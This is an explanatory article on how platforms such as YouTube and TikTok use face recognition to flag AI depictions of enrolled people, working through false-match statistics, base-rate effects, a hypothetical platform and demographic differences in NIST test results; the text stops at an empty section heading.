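# False matches when automatically enforcing rules against AI depictions of real people

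## How platforms search uploads for AI depictions of a person

Likeness detection is the automated search of newly uploaded images and videos for the faces of people who have asked a platform to look for them. It is meant to find AI depictions of those people, which are images or videos made or altered by AI that show a recognisable real person. Most people call the deceptive ones deepfakes. YouTube opened its system to a first group of ordinary creators in October 2025 and has since extended it to almost any adult user. TikTok began releasing its own tool worldwide on 20 November 2026. According to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), the tool lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI content that uses their image without consent. In the United States, a bill called the NO FAKES Act would require platforms to act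 quickly on such reports.

Platforms search uploads with face recognition software, which can mistake a stranger for the person who registered. Even when it identifies the right person, the video may be genuine footage, an AI depiction the person agreed to, or satire that the platform's rules allow. A small site could have a moderator review these cases one by one. YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day, according to the Argentine news site El Destape's *Nuevas reglas en la cultura digital* (2026), so an error that happens once in a million uploads would happen about twenty times a day.

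### From a selfie to a flag

A person first enrols by giving the platform one or more reference pictures of their face, usually after proving who they are. A neural network converts the pictures into a face template, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred. Developers train the network so that pictures of the same person produce lists that are close together and pictures of different people produce lists that are far apart. The platform stores the templates of all enrolled people in a gallery, and N is the number of people enrolled.

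When someone uploads a video, the software finds the faces in it, which are called probes. It makes a template from each probe, in the same way as it made the gallery templates, and compares it with every template in the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the two templates are. If a score reaches a threshold the platform set in advance, the system reports a match and flags the upload. A person then reviews the flag and decides what to do.

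Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.70. The face of a woman in a cooking video scores 0.74 against one enrolled actress and below 0.45 against everyone else in the gallery, so the system reports a match with the actress. The score measures how similar the lists of numbers representing the two faces are. It does not mean there is a 74% chance that the woman is the actress, because that chance also depends on how many faces the gallery holds and how often the actress appears in uploads.

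Unlocking a phone with a face uses the same technology for an easier problem, called one-to-one matching or verification. The phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's template and decides whether they are the same person. A likeness search is one-to-many matching, or identification, because the software compares each probe with all N templates in the gallery and any of them can produce a match. Let s(p, g) be the score between a probe p and a template g, and let t be the threshold. One-to-one matching succeeds if s(p, g) ≥ t for the one template g that the user has named. A likeness search reports a match if s(p, g) ≥ t for at least one of the N templates, so each template adds another chance of mistaking a stranger for somebody else.

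Because of that difference, engineers measure false matches in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one match. FPIR rises with N because each added template is another face that the person being searched for might resemble, so a system with an FMR of one in a million can still have a high FPIR if the gallery is large.

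The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is how often a search for someone in the gallery fails to return that person. Raising the threshold lowers FMR and FPIR but raises FNIR, so a platform that wants to flag fewer strangers with the same software has to let more fakes through.

Engineers devised these rates for photographs of real people, but a likeness search also has to handle AI-generated faces. The natural convention is to treat an AI depiction of an enrolled person as a search for that person, so a missed deepfake adds to FNIR. But if the system flags a real clip of an enrolled person, none of the three rates counts an error, because the match is correct, even though a rule against AI depictions doesn't apply to that clip.

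### YouTube's likeness detection

According to YouTube's help page, the owner or manager of a channel, who must be over 18, enrols by agreeing to the use of biometric technology and submitting a government-issued identity document and a short selfie video. The check can take up to five days, and YouTube says it guards against fraudulent and abusive uses of the tool. An obvious example would be enrolling somebody else's face. Comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity card is a one-to-one problem. YouTube builds the template from the selfie video and from the person's face in videos they have already uploaded. If several people appear on one channel, each has to enrol separately.

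The system then searches each new upload once. It does not search older videos. PPC Land pointed out when YouTube widened access in May 2026 that enrolling therefore does nothing about a fake that is already online. The victim has to find and report that video manually.

To find enrolled faces, the software has to scan every face in a video, including those of children and of adults who have never heard of the feature. YouTube says that it immediately discards the data for any face that does not match an enrolled person, and that the tool cannot identify anybody else. The software has no template for a passer-by who never enrolled, so it cannot tell who she is. But if her face scores above the threshold against an enrolled person, it counts as a match, so the promise to discard her data does not apply, and the video goes into that person's review list with her face in it.

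YouTube also warns enrolled people that the list may contain real footage of them, such as short clips of their own videos that other channels have reposted. Its privacy rules do not allow the removal of such clips, although the person can make a copyright request. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* describes the tool as a search for a participant's likeness "in AI-generated content", but the results evidently include some real video too.

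Flagged videos appear in a list that the enrolled person can filter by number of views or channel size. For each video, that person (or a manager or editor of their channel) can ask for removal on privacy or copyright grounds, or archive the match and leave the video online. A privacy request goes to YouTube's staff, who may see a still from the selfie video to help them recognise the face. Staff can refuse the request, and YouTube warned in its announcement that "detection does not guarantee removal".

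By August 2026 a complaint could also take the form of a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. Luis Rijo, who founded the marketing news site PPC Land, stresses in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) that a person or their representative files such a claim, whereas copyright matches come from Content ID, YouTube's automated system for finding copies of registered recordings. So a face match at YouTube does not block a video until somebody acts on it. YouTube likens likeness detection to Content ID, but the comparison is only partly useful. Content ID relies on digital fingerprints, which are identifiers that software computes from a particular recording. A face has no single original to compare against, since its appearance changes with age, light and camera angle. It can also closely resemble the face of somebody unrelated.

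In March 2026 Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, said that creators had asked for the removal of relatively few videos over the previous year, and that most of what they found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. This gives a partial idea of how often flags matter, but it is weak evidence about errors, because a creator might leave a flagged video alone whether it is a harmless AI tribute, a repost of real footage, or a video of a stranger. The remark also describes people who make videos for a living, and the gallery of enrolled faces has changed a good deal since then.

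YouTube enlarged the gallery in steps. The project began with a partnership with the talent agency CAA in December 2024, and the first named testers, among them MrBeast and Marques Brownlee, followed in April 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). In September 2025 YouTube promised access to everyone in its Partner Program, through which creators earn money from their videos (Axios, *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*). The first wave got it on 21 October, and MacRumors (2025) expected the rest to have it by January 2026. A pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists followed on 10 March 2026, then talent agencies and the entertainers they represent in April. On 16 May YouTube announced that it would open the tool to all creators aged 18 or over. It would treat virtually any eligible user as a creator, according to Android Authority's *YouTube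 will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026). The latest step was enrolment through the mobile app, which Bell (2026) reported on 8 December in *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection*.

At the end of September 2026 YouTube announced that it would add speaking-voice matching to its face matching, which Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, expected later in the year. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes the voice check as an extra layer meant to make matches more accurate. Whether it does will depend on how YouTube combines the two checks. A stranger who looks like an enrolled person will seldom also sound like them, so requiring both to match would remove many false matches, but would miss silent clips and fakes with a different voice on the soundtrack. Accepting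 either one would catch more fakes but add a new source of error. YouTube has a separate tool for singing voices, which Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced on 4 December. The artist can request removal or leave the song up but, as Flynn (2026) notes in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, cannot yet earn money from it the way a copyright holder can with Content ID.

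These extensions matter for false matches because the system compares each face in an upload with every enrolled person, so each new enrolment adds chances for error. MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* gives the number of eligible Partner Program creators as 4 million. If all of them enrolled, and each of the 20 million daily uploads showed just one face, the system would make 80 trillion comparisons a day. The true figure could be far lower, since many eligible people will not enrol, or higher, since many videos show more than one face and the tool is now open well beyond the Partner Program. YouTube's help page for the feature gives no threshold or error rates, so outsiders have to estimate them.

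### Four questions about every flag

A platform that enforces a rule against AI depictions has to decide whether a flagged upload shows the enrolled person, whether someone made or altered the picture with AI, whether the person authorised it and, if not, whether an exemption applies, such as one for parody or news. Face matching helps answer only the first of these questions.

YouTube's dispute process covers nearly the same questions. In August 2026, it announced four grounds on which an uploader can contest a likeness claim, each corresponding to one of those questions.

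| Question | What helps to answer it | YouTube's ground for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Is it this person? | Face matching, and a human look at the video | Claimed Content Doesn't Appear |
| Is it AI-made? | The original recording, or an AI-content detector (software that estimates whether AI made or altered a file) | Content Not Altered or Made with AI |
| Was it authorised? | A signed release, or the enrolled person's own account | Explicit Consent |
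| Is it exempt? | Judgement about purpose and context | Parody, Satire, or Public Interest |

An upload can fail any one of these conditions and meet the others. Suppose an advertiser generates an image of a model who is not a real person, and the face scores as a match with an enrolled singer. The picture is AI-made and nobody authorised it, but it does not show the singer. Or suppose the singer's record label uses AI to make her appear to speak Portuguese in a promotional clip. The face match and the suspicion of AI are both correct, but the clip should stay up because she signed a contract for it. A better face matcher would help with the advertisement but not the clip.

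YouTube's privacy guidelines require more than a face match. A person must be "uniquely identifiable" in the video, meaning that other people could recognise them, and a fleeting image would probably not qualify. Software can match a face that crosses the back of a crowd for half a second, too briefly for any viewer to notice. The guidelines also require a realistic likeness, so a crude cartoon of a senator would not qualify for removal even if the software matched it closely.

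YouTube considers whether the uploader has told viewers that the content is synthetic, but according to Rijo it also states that such a label gives no permission to use someone's likeness. An honest label therefore shows that the video is AI-made, but not that the person depicted consented.

The enrolled person sees the flag first, and she knows whether she was ever in the place the video shows and whether she signed a release. But she is a poor judge of whether a sketch that mocks her counts as satire, and a politician has an obvious motive to remove criticism. YouTube's own staff make that decision, and the company says it preserves parody and satire even when the target is a world leader.

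### Whom a mistake can hurt

False matches most visibly harm the uploader, who loses the audience and any income a legitimate video would have brought if a likeness claim takes it out of public view. Formally, the damage is limited to that video. Social Media Today reports that, according to YouTube, a claim adds no strike to the channel and does not affect its standing.

A lookalike is a person whose face scores as a match with an unrelated enrolled person. A false match can lead a platform to treat the lookalike's real face as a forgery of the enrolled person's. If the video is on the lookalike's own channel, she will get the notice, but her next video may well produce the same match because the same software will be checking the same face. If she appears in a friend's wedding video, the notice goes to the friend, and she may never learn that the platform treated her face as a fake.

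Mistakes also make more work for the enrolled person, because each wrong flag adds a video to watch before reaching an actual impersonation. Filtering the list by views helps with fakes that have already spread, but new fakes, which take the least effort to stop, start with almost no views and are easy to miss among reposted clips and videos of strangers. Impersonations that the search misses never reach the list, and YouTube asks people who come across one to report it themselves.

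## Estimating how many flags will be wrong

Before switching on its system, a platform can estimate how many strangers the system will flag. It needs to know the software's FMR at the chosen threshold, the number of people in the gallery and the number of faces it will search each day. To estimate what share of all flags will be wrong, it also has to guess how often AI depictions of enrolled people turn up in uploads.

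### From one comparison to a whole gallery

Take a stranger, meaning somebody who never enrolled, and compare her face with one template in the gallery. The chance that the score reaches the threshold is the FMR, so the chance that it stays below is 1 − FMR. The system makes the same comparison with all N templates, and it leaves her alone only if every score stays below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, which means that the result of one tells you nothing about the result of another, the chance of that is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times. In all other cases the system reports at least one false match, so

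FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If N × FMR is much less than 1, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

The simpler formula is always too high, because it counts a stranger twice if she matches two enrolled people. The excess is about 0.5% of the exact value when N × FMR is 0.01, and about 5% when it is 0.1. When N × FMR is 1, the simpler formula gives 100% and the exact one gives 63%. When N × FMR is above 1, it can't be a probability, but it is still the average number of enrolled people a stranger will match.

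The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition software. In *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) illustrates the formula with a casino that keeps a gallery of 500 known cheats and uses software with an FMR of 1 in a million. The FPIR is 500 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the system will mistake about 5 of them for cheats.

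Security guards can probably deal with five false alarms a day. If the casino listed ten times as many cheats, there would be fifty. With a million people in the gallery and the same FMR, the system would wrongly flag about 6,300 of the 10,000 visitors. Grother says operators usually respond to a growing gallery by raising the threshold to bring the FPIR back down.

The formula doesn't fit all software. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, most search algorithms compare the probe with each template in turn, but a "significant minority" work differently. Some of these hold down the highest scores that strangers receive, so the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. For them, an FMR from one-to-one tests doesn't predict the number of false alarms, so the owner has to measure it with real searches. These algorithms probably also miss more correct matches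 as the gallery grows, because they lower some of those scores too, much as if the owner had raised the threshold.

### How accurate face search is now

NIST's one-to-many tests search for faces in galleries of up to 12 million people. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, by the face recognition vendor Neurotechnology, describes two ways of scoring them. "Investigation" tests have no threshold, and a person reviews the candidates. In "identification" tests, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people who aren't in the gallery return a false match (an FPIR of 0.3%), then counts how many enrolled people the software misses. A likeness search is closer to identification, because the platform needs most searches to return nothing. The published error rate in both kinds of test is the rate of misses, so a vendor's excellent score is little help in estimating how many strangers its software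 would flag on a platform.

The newest results are from August 2026, when IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier of biometric systems, announced that its algorithm came first in every mugshot test, including the search of 12 million people. It also said that its errors in matching border photographs to visa photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that the Japanese company NEC had the best result on the 12 million mugshots in March 2025, with errors in about 0.07% of searches.

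With good photographs, a larger gallery worsens these results only slightly. Neurotechnology reports that in March 2023 the best algorithm missed 0.10% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million and 0.12% in a gallery of 12 million, both at an FPIR of 0.3%. An operator could therefore make its gallery more than seven times larger, raise the threshold enough to hold the FPIR steady, and miss only another 2 people in 10,000.

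Someone filming a wedding doesn't control the light, the distance and the angle of the head as a police photographer does. Grother calls the range of conditions in which face recognition should work the "capture envelope", and shows that both false matches and misses increase outside it. Comparing a face only 32 by 24 pixels with a sharper picture can produce a high score for two different people, and the FMR rises as the head turns away from the camera. A platform should therefore expect the most false matches on small, side-on faces, which are common among people in the background of a video. It could decline to search very small faces, in line with Grother's advice to keep such pictures out of the network, but it would then miss any fake that appears at that size.

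Poor pictures also make enrolled people harder to find. In the 2023 results, the best algorithm missed 0.65% of people photographed by a cheap webcam, 4.77% of those photographed by an immigration kiosk, and 5.89% of those seen in profile, again at an FPIR of 0.3%. The software has been improving quickly on such pictures. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, found that even the better algorithms often had error rates above 20% on kiosk photographs. In a 2025 talk, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Brendan Klare of the face recognition company ROC compared the best recent algorithms with the best ones more than three years old. He found almost no gain on mugshots in one-to-one tests, but more than a threefold reduction in errors when the head was turned by more than 45 degrees.

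Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, and current algorithms ranked it first when he searched with later photographs, including one with his head turned by 90 degrees. But this example involves only one man's face and tests whether software can find someone who is in the gallery. It doesn't measure how often a blurred picture of someone outside the gallery would have matched one of the people in it.

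### An invented platform

Platforms do not publish the numbers needed to work out how many of their flags are wrong, so this section uses an invented platform, with round figures to make the arithmetic easy.

The platform has 1,000,000 enrolled people and searches 10 million faces a day. Of those faces, 2,000 are AI depictions of enrolled people. Another 50,000 come from real footage of enrolled people, such as interviews, holiday videos and clips that fans have reposted. The remaining 9,948,000 belong to strangers. The software compares each face with each template in turn, so the formula applies.

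Suppose the platform first sets its threshold for an FMR of 1 in a million. Apple claims about that rate for Face ID, where it works well because a phone holds only one template. Here N × FMR is 1, so 63% of strangers match at least one person. The system flags about 6.3 million strangers every day, too many for people to review.

The platform therefore raises the threshold until the FMR is 1 in a billion. N × FMR is now 0.001, so the system flags about one stranger in a thousand. Suppose it still finds 95% of the enrolled people who appear, whether the picture is real or AI-made. That is roughly what the best algorithm managed on kiosk and profile photographs in 2023, although nobody should assume that AI-generated faces behave like either of them. A day's flags then look like this:

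| Whose face it is | Faces searched | Flags | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI depiction of an enrolled person | 2,000 | 1,900 | 3% |
| Real footage of an enrolled person | 50,000 | 47,500 | 80% |
| A stranger | 9,948,000 | 9,950 | 17% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 59,350 | 100% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Only AI depictions count as correct under this rule, so precision is 1,900 divided by 59,350, or about 3%. The face matcher is fairly accurate, since about 83% of the flagged videos show the enrolled person, but most of those videos are real.

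If the software still found 95% of enrolled faces whatever the threshold, a lower FMR would have these effects:

| FMR | N × FMR | FPIR | Strangers flagged a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 6.3 million | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 947,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 99,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 9,950 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 995 | 3.8% |

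A platform that raised the threshold to reach the lower rows would also miss more fakes. Even ignoring those misses, precision hardly improves at the bottom of the table. A perfect face matcher that never flagged a stranger would have a precision of just under 4%, because it would still flag 25 real clips for every AI depiction. To do better, the platform has to tell real footage from AI-made footage, for example with an AI-content detector.

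NIST's identification tests use an FPIR of 0.3%, which would flag about 30,000 strangers a day on this platform. At an FMR of 1 in a billion, the 80 trillion daily comparisons estimated earlier for YouTube's Partner Program would produce about 80,000 false matches a day.

### Why rare fakes make most flags wrong

The low precision comes mostly from the base rate, the share of searched faces that really are AI depictions of an enrolled person. On the invented platform, it is 2,000 in 10 million, or 1 in 5,000. A flag is useful evidence because it raises the chance that a face is such a depiction about 160-fold, to about 1 in 31. But the flag is still probably wrong because the chance was so small to begin with.

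The share of AI depictions that the system flags (95%) is easy to confuse with the share of its flags that are AI depictions (3%). A company could truthfully say that its software clears 99.9% of strangers, and the platform would still flag five times as many strangers as fakes, because the uploads contain about 5,000 strangers for every fake.

Precision can therefore change a lot while the software stays the same. If a scandal or an election brought ten times as many fakes of enrolled people, 20,000 a day, the system would flag 19,000 of them. The flags for real clips and strangers would barely change, so precision would rise to about 25%, then fall back when the surge ended. A platform that published a precision figure measured during the surge would mislead readers about how the system performs in an ordinary week.

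The base rate also differs between enrolled people. The 9,950 false matches with strangers are spread over a million enrolled people, so each person gets one about every hundred days on average. A famous singer might have dozens of fakes and hundreds of real clips in her list each day, and she would hardly notice the strangers. A schoolteacher who enrolled as a precaution may never appear in a fake or in anyone else's video, so nearly every flag he gets will be a stranger, but he will get only three or four a year.

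YouTube now lets almost any adult enrol, and many of the newer members are presumably more like the schoolteacher than the singer. Each would have few flags to review, and most would be wrong. The effect on uploaders is worse, because the number of wrongly flagged uploads grows in proportion to N.

### Has anyone measured an error rate of 1 in a billion?

Measuring such a small rate takes a lot of data. If the FMR is 1 in a billion, a billion comparisons between different people will contain one false match on average, which is too few to estimate the rate. To see about a hundred false matches, a tester needs 100 billion comparisons, which takes photographs of about 450,000 people, each compared with all the others. Klare says that one-to-one tests mostly report misses at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. He would like them to go down to 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, but admits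 there would be a "large data burden".

One-to-many tests can measure low false match rates more easily, because a single search of a large gallery involves millions of comparisons. For their 2021 report, Grother and colleagues ran 331,201 searches for people who were not in a gallery of 12 million, which makes almost 4 trillion comparisons. At an FPIR of 0.25%, about 828 of those searches returned a false match. In a footnote, they divide 828 by 4 trillion to get an FMR of about 1 in 5 billion, and add that the calculation only makes sense for algorithms that make 12 million separate comparisons in each search.

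So the answer for mugshots is yes. If anything, the software may do better than the figure suggests, because some of the apparent false matches were correct matches of people whom the police had recorded under two identities. Klare similarly suspects human labeling errors in one-to-one tests when all the best algorithms disagree with the labels on the same pairs of mugshots.

Applying 1 in a billion to uploads is an extrapolation, though. None of the six sets of pictures in the 2021 report came from a video platform. They were frontal mugshots, profile mugshots, webcam pictures, visa-style portraits, border photographs and kiosk photographs. NIST has tested face recognition in video separately, and Klare has urged it to make that test part of its regular benchmarks.

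A threshold that gives an FMR of 1 in a billion on mugshots will probably give a higher one on small, blurred or turned faces. If it were ten times higher (the "1 in 100 million" row of the table), the invented platform would flag 99,000 strangers a day, twice as many as the real clips of enrolled people. The FMR also differs between demographic groups, so an average could look acceptable while some people were flagged far more often than others.

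A platform can estimate the FMR from its own flags instead of relying on NIST. The invented platform makes 10 trillion comparisons a day, more than twice as many as in the 2021 test. Staff could draw 1,000 flags at random and count those that show a stranger. They should find about 170, give or take 25 from chance alone. Multiplying the share of strangers in the sample by all 59,350 flags gives an estimate of the number of strangers flagged, and dividing that by the number of comparisons gives the FMR on the platform's own uploads. The weakness of this method is that staff will also mistake some close lookalikes for the enrolled person.

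### Why the same strangers get flagged again

The formula assumes that searches are independent, but the same people appear in many uploads, and their faces change little between videos.

A woman who is not enrolled posts a cooking video on the invented platform every day. If each video had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, she would have about a 31% chance of being flagged at least once in a year, and most people in her position who were flagged would be flagged only once. If the result instead depended entirely on her face, 999 of every thousand such cooks would never be flagged, and the one who resembles an enrolled person would be flagged 365 times a year. In both cases, the platform would count about 365 false flags a year for every thousand cooks.

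Real cases will fall in between, because lighting, angle and make-up change the score. A lookalike whose score is usually well above the threshold will be flagged nearly every time, and one whose score is close to it will be flagged now and then. Averages add whether or not the comparisons are independent, so the average number of false matches per search is still N × FMR. Dependence changes how the platform's mistakes are distributed among people, so even an FPIR of 0.1% can be a constant problem for a few of them.

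Repeated faces also make the daily total less predictable. If false matches were independent, the total would normally stay within a couple of hundred of 9,950. But suppose a television presenter who resembles an enrolled person announces an election result, and viewers upload 3,000 copies of the clip. The platform makes 3,000 more false matches that day, all from one man's face. An estimate based on one photograph per person, as in NIST's galleries of 12 million mugshots, does not account for such spikes.

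### What YouTube has said about its flags

YouTube has not published the share of flags that lead to a removal request. According to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*, the company has described the number of removals so far as "very small". That agrees with Hanif's remark about creators' requests. Neither includes the number of videos the system had flagged, so they don't give a rate.

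Even the share of flags that lead to removal requests would be hard to interpret. On the invented platform, enrolled people would act on about 3% of flags if they requested the removal of every AI depiction in their lists and nothing else, and about 1.6% if they chose to leave half of those depictions online. So a low share would not show that the system was flagging large numbers of strangers. Copyright requests for reposted clips would make the share even harder to interpret.

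YouTube could nearly fill in the first table above by asking enrolled people who dismiss a match whether the video showed somebody else, real footage of them or an AI depiction they didn't mind. Counting the uploaders who dispute a claim because the person doesn't appear in the video would help a little, but it would only cover matches that somebody had already acted on.

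## Error rates that differ between demographic groups

A false match rate of 1 in a billion is an average over all the pairs of faces a system compares, but face recognition software confuses some people with strangers far more often than others. In NIST's tests, false matches are generally more common among women, people born in East Asia or Africa, the very young, and the old.

### How one threshold gives different error rates

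Suppose a tester plots the similarity scores for many pairs of different people from one group. Most of the scores are low, with a thin tail at the high end. Pairs that score above the threshold are false matches. If the network makes faces in one group look slightly more alike than faces in another, that group's whole curve moves up a little, and much more of its tail crosses the threshold.

Suppose the scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, and the threshold lies six standard deviations above B's average. B's FMR is then about 1 in a billion. If A's average score is half a standard deviation higher than B's, A's FMR is about 1 in 53 million, which is 19 times as high. If it is a full standard deviation higher, A's FMR is about 290 times as high. With a threshold only three standard deviations above B's average, the same half-deviation difference would make A's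 FMR less than five times as high. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the ratio between the groups' FMRs may still grow as a platform raises its threshold.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false match rates vary between groups even when the photographs are good, because an algorithm's score curves differ from group to group. One possible cause is that the developer trained the network on too few faces from some groups. Grother's 2026 talk supports this indirectly, since he notes that some Chinese algorithms have a low false match rate on Chinese faces. NIST says specialists widely believe that false match rates in fingerprint and iris recognition don't depend on demographic group.

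### NIST's results for pairs of faces

NIST published its first large study of how face recognition errors differ between demographic groups in December 2019. According to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race Age Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), it used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US government databases and none from social media or video surveillance. NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and missed match rates often by a factor of less than 3. With good photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people, and least common among Eastern Europeans.

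The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, responded to the study with a rebuttal, *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020). It stressed that the most accurate one-to-many algorithms in NIST's own results had "undetectable" differences between groups. NIST had also said that the size of the gap depended on the algorithm.

More recent results still show large gaps. For its one-to-one tests, NIST compares good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It fixes one threshold for each algorithm, to give an FMR of about 1 in 33,000 overall. Grother showed the results for a March 2023 algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics:

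| Group | FMR at the same threshold |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The false match rate for the Nigerian women is about 220 times that for the Polish men. Both rates are for comparisons between people in the same demographic group. When Grother compared young men from different parts of the world, such as Poland and Ghana, many of the rates were about 1 in a million or lower. The strangers a likeness search flags will therefore usually share the enrolled person's sex and regional origin, and often their age.

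A platform would use a far stricter threshold than 1 in 33,000, so these rates would not apply to it directly. The ratios might also differ, and the bell curve example gives some reason to expect them to be larger.

### NIST's results for searches

*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (NIST, 2025) describes NIST's separate test of one-to-many search. The gallery contains border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults in eight groups: women and men born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST searches it with 858,098 better photographs, taken at application offices with proper cameras. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the gallery returns a false match, then uses that threshold for the other seven groups.

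In June 2026 Grother drew attention to an algorithm with a false positive identification rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women, about 31 times its rate for Eastern European women. The order of the panels in his chart suggests that the algorithm came from Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police.

Part of this gap comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman is compared with more than three times as many people she might plausibly match. If all false matches are within a person's own group, dividing each FPIR by the size of that group gives an FMR of about 1 in 1.5 million for East Asian women and 1 in 14 million for Eastern European women. By this estimate, the software confuses two East Asian women about nine times as often as two Eastern European women, and the make-up of the gallery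 accounts for the rest of the gap.

NIST's test gallery includes only 10,675 West African women, so their false positive identification rate (FPIR) understates how easily software confuses them. NIST points to one algorithm whose estimated false match rate (FMR) for West African women is about 60 times its rate for European women. On a platform where many West African women had enrolled, that weakness would produce far more false flags than in NIST's test.

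The FPIR for East Asian women ranges from about 2 in 5 to about 1 in 1,600 among the 38 algorithms in Grother's chart, and just over half of them did worse than the one he marked. Only about four had a rate for East Asian women that was at most roughly three times their rate for Eastern European women. ITIF was right that some algorithms have fairly even error rates across groups, but a platform that chose its software without checking would probably not get one of them.

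### Who enrols, who uploads and who matches whom

The formula in the previous section, FPIR ≈ N × FMR, assumes one FMR for everybody. NIST extends it to a gallery of several groups. Let n₁, n₂ and so on be the number of enrolled people in each group, and let FMRᵢⱼ be the rate at which people in group i falsely match people in group j. For a stranger from group i,

FPIRᵢ ≈ FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + …

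Multiplying the expected number of false matches per search by the number of searches for strangers from group i gives the expected number of false matches for that group. The full table of FMRᵢⱼ values is called the cross-demographic false match rate matrix.

NIST works through an example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is therefore about 20,000 × 1/100,000, or 20%, for women and about 80,000 × 1/10,000,000, or 0.8%, for men. If the system searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, it makes about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men. Women get 96% of the false matches although they make up only a fifth of the gallery.

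Changing the gallery changes the result, even with the same software and threshold:

| Enrolled from A | Enrolled from B | False matches per 1,000 searches, A | False matches per 1,000 searches, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 200 | 8 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 800 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 10 | 10 |

These figures count every false match. By the exact formula, 181 strangers from A have at least one false match in the first row, and about 550 do in the second. The two groups have equal rates only when B makes up 99% of the gallery.

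The mix of uploads can also hide a difference in error rates. With the gallery in the first row, suppose only 80 of the 2,000 searches were for strangers from A. The system would make about 16 false matches for A and 15 for B, which would look fair in a table of totals even though each person from A would be 25 times as likely to be flagged as each person from B.

The demographic make-up of a gallery can affect each group's chance of a false match, which researchers call the watchlist imbalance effect. It can appear even if the software is equally accurate for every group in one-to-one tests. *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) gives the example of two groups that each have an FMR of 1 in 2,000 within the group and 1 in 100,000 between groups. If one group makes up 90% of a small gallery, its members are, by the formula,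 more than seven times as likely as the others to get a false match.

They then tested the effect on photographs of about 13,000 people, using the open-source face recognition system ArcFace. At the threshold they used, the false match rate (FMR) was 0.414% among women and 0.115% among men. As expected, women had more false matches than men in a balanced gallery, and adding more women widened the gap. When men made up 75% of the gallery, the two groups had nearly the same rate of false matches, and when men made up 90%, their rate was higher than women's. Results were similar for skin tone, with an FMR of 0.166% among dark-skinned people and 0.021% among light-skinned people.

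The formula predicted the ratio between groups well, but its absolute figures were sometimes wrong by more than 20 percentage points. The galleries had at most 2,000 people, and the threshold was lax enough to falsely match a large share of strangers, so the experiment is better evidence for the pattern than for any particular number.

Enrolment could strongly affect how often each group is falsely flagged. Suppose group A makes up 20% of both the invented platform's enrolled people and the strangers in its uploads, and that the FMR is 1 in 100 million within A, 1 in a billion within B and zero between them. The average over all comparisons is still about 1 in a billion. Each day the system flags about 4,000 strangers from A, or 0.2% of them, and about 6,400 from B, or 0.08%. The rate for A is 2.5 times the rate for B, rather than ten times, because A has a quarter as many enrolled people.

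If the tool then becomes popular in a country where most people belong to A, A might grow to half of the gallery while the gallery stays at a million. Daily flags would rise to about 9,900 for A and fall to about 4,000 for B, even with no change to the software. A stranger from A would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as one from B. YouTube's gallery has expanded from a talent agency's clients to almost any adult user in two years, so an error rate measured at an earlier stage is a poor guide to how errors are divided between groups now.

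In measured tables of false match rates between demographic groups, no rate is zero. NIST warns that false matches between groups are "not insignificant" and gives the example of girls and boys aged 12 to 20, whom some software falsely matches with each other fairly often.

### Blurred and low-resolution faces

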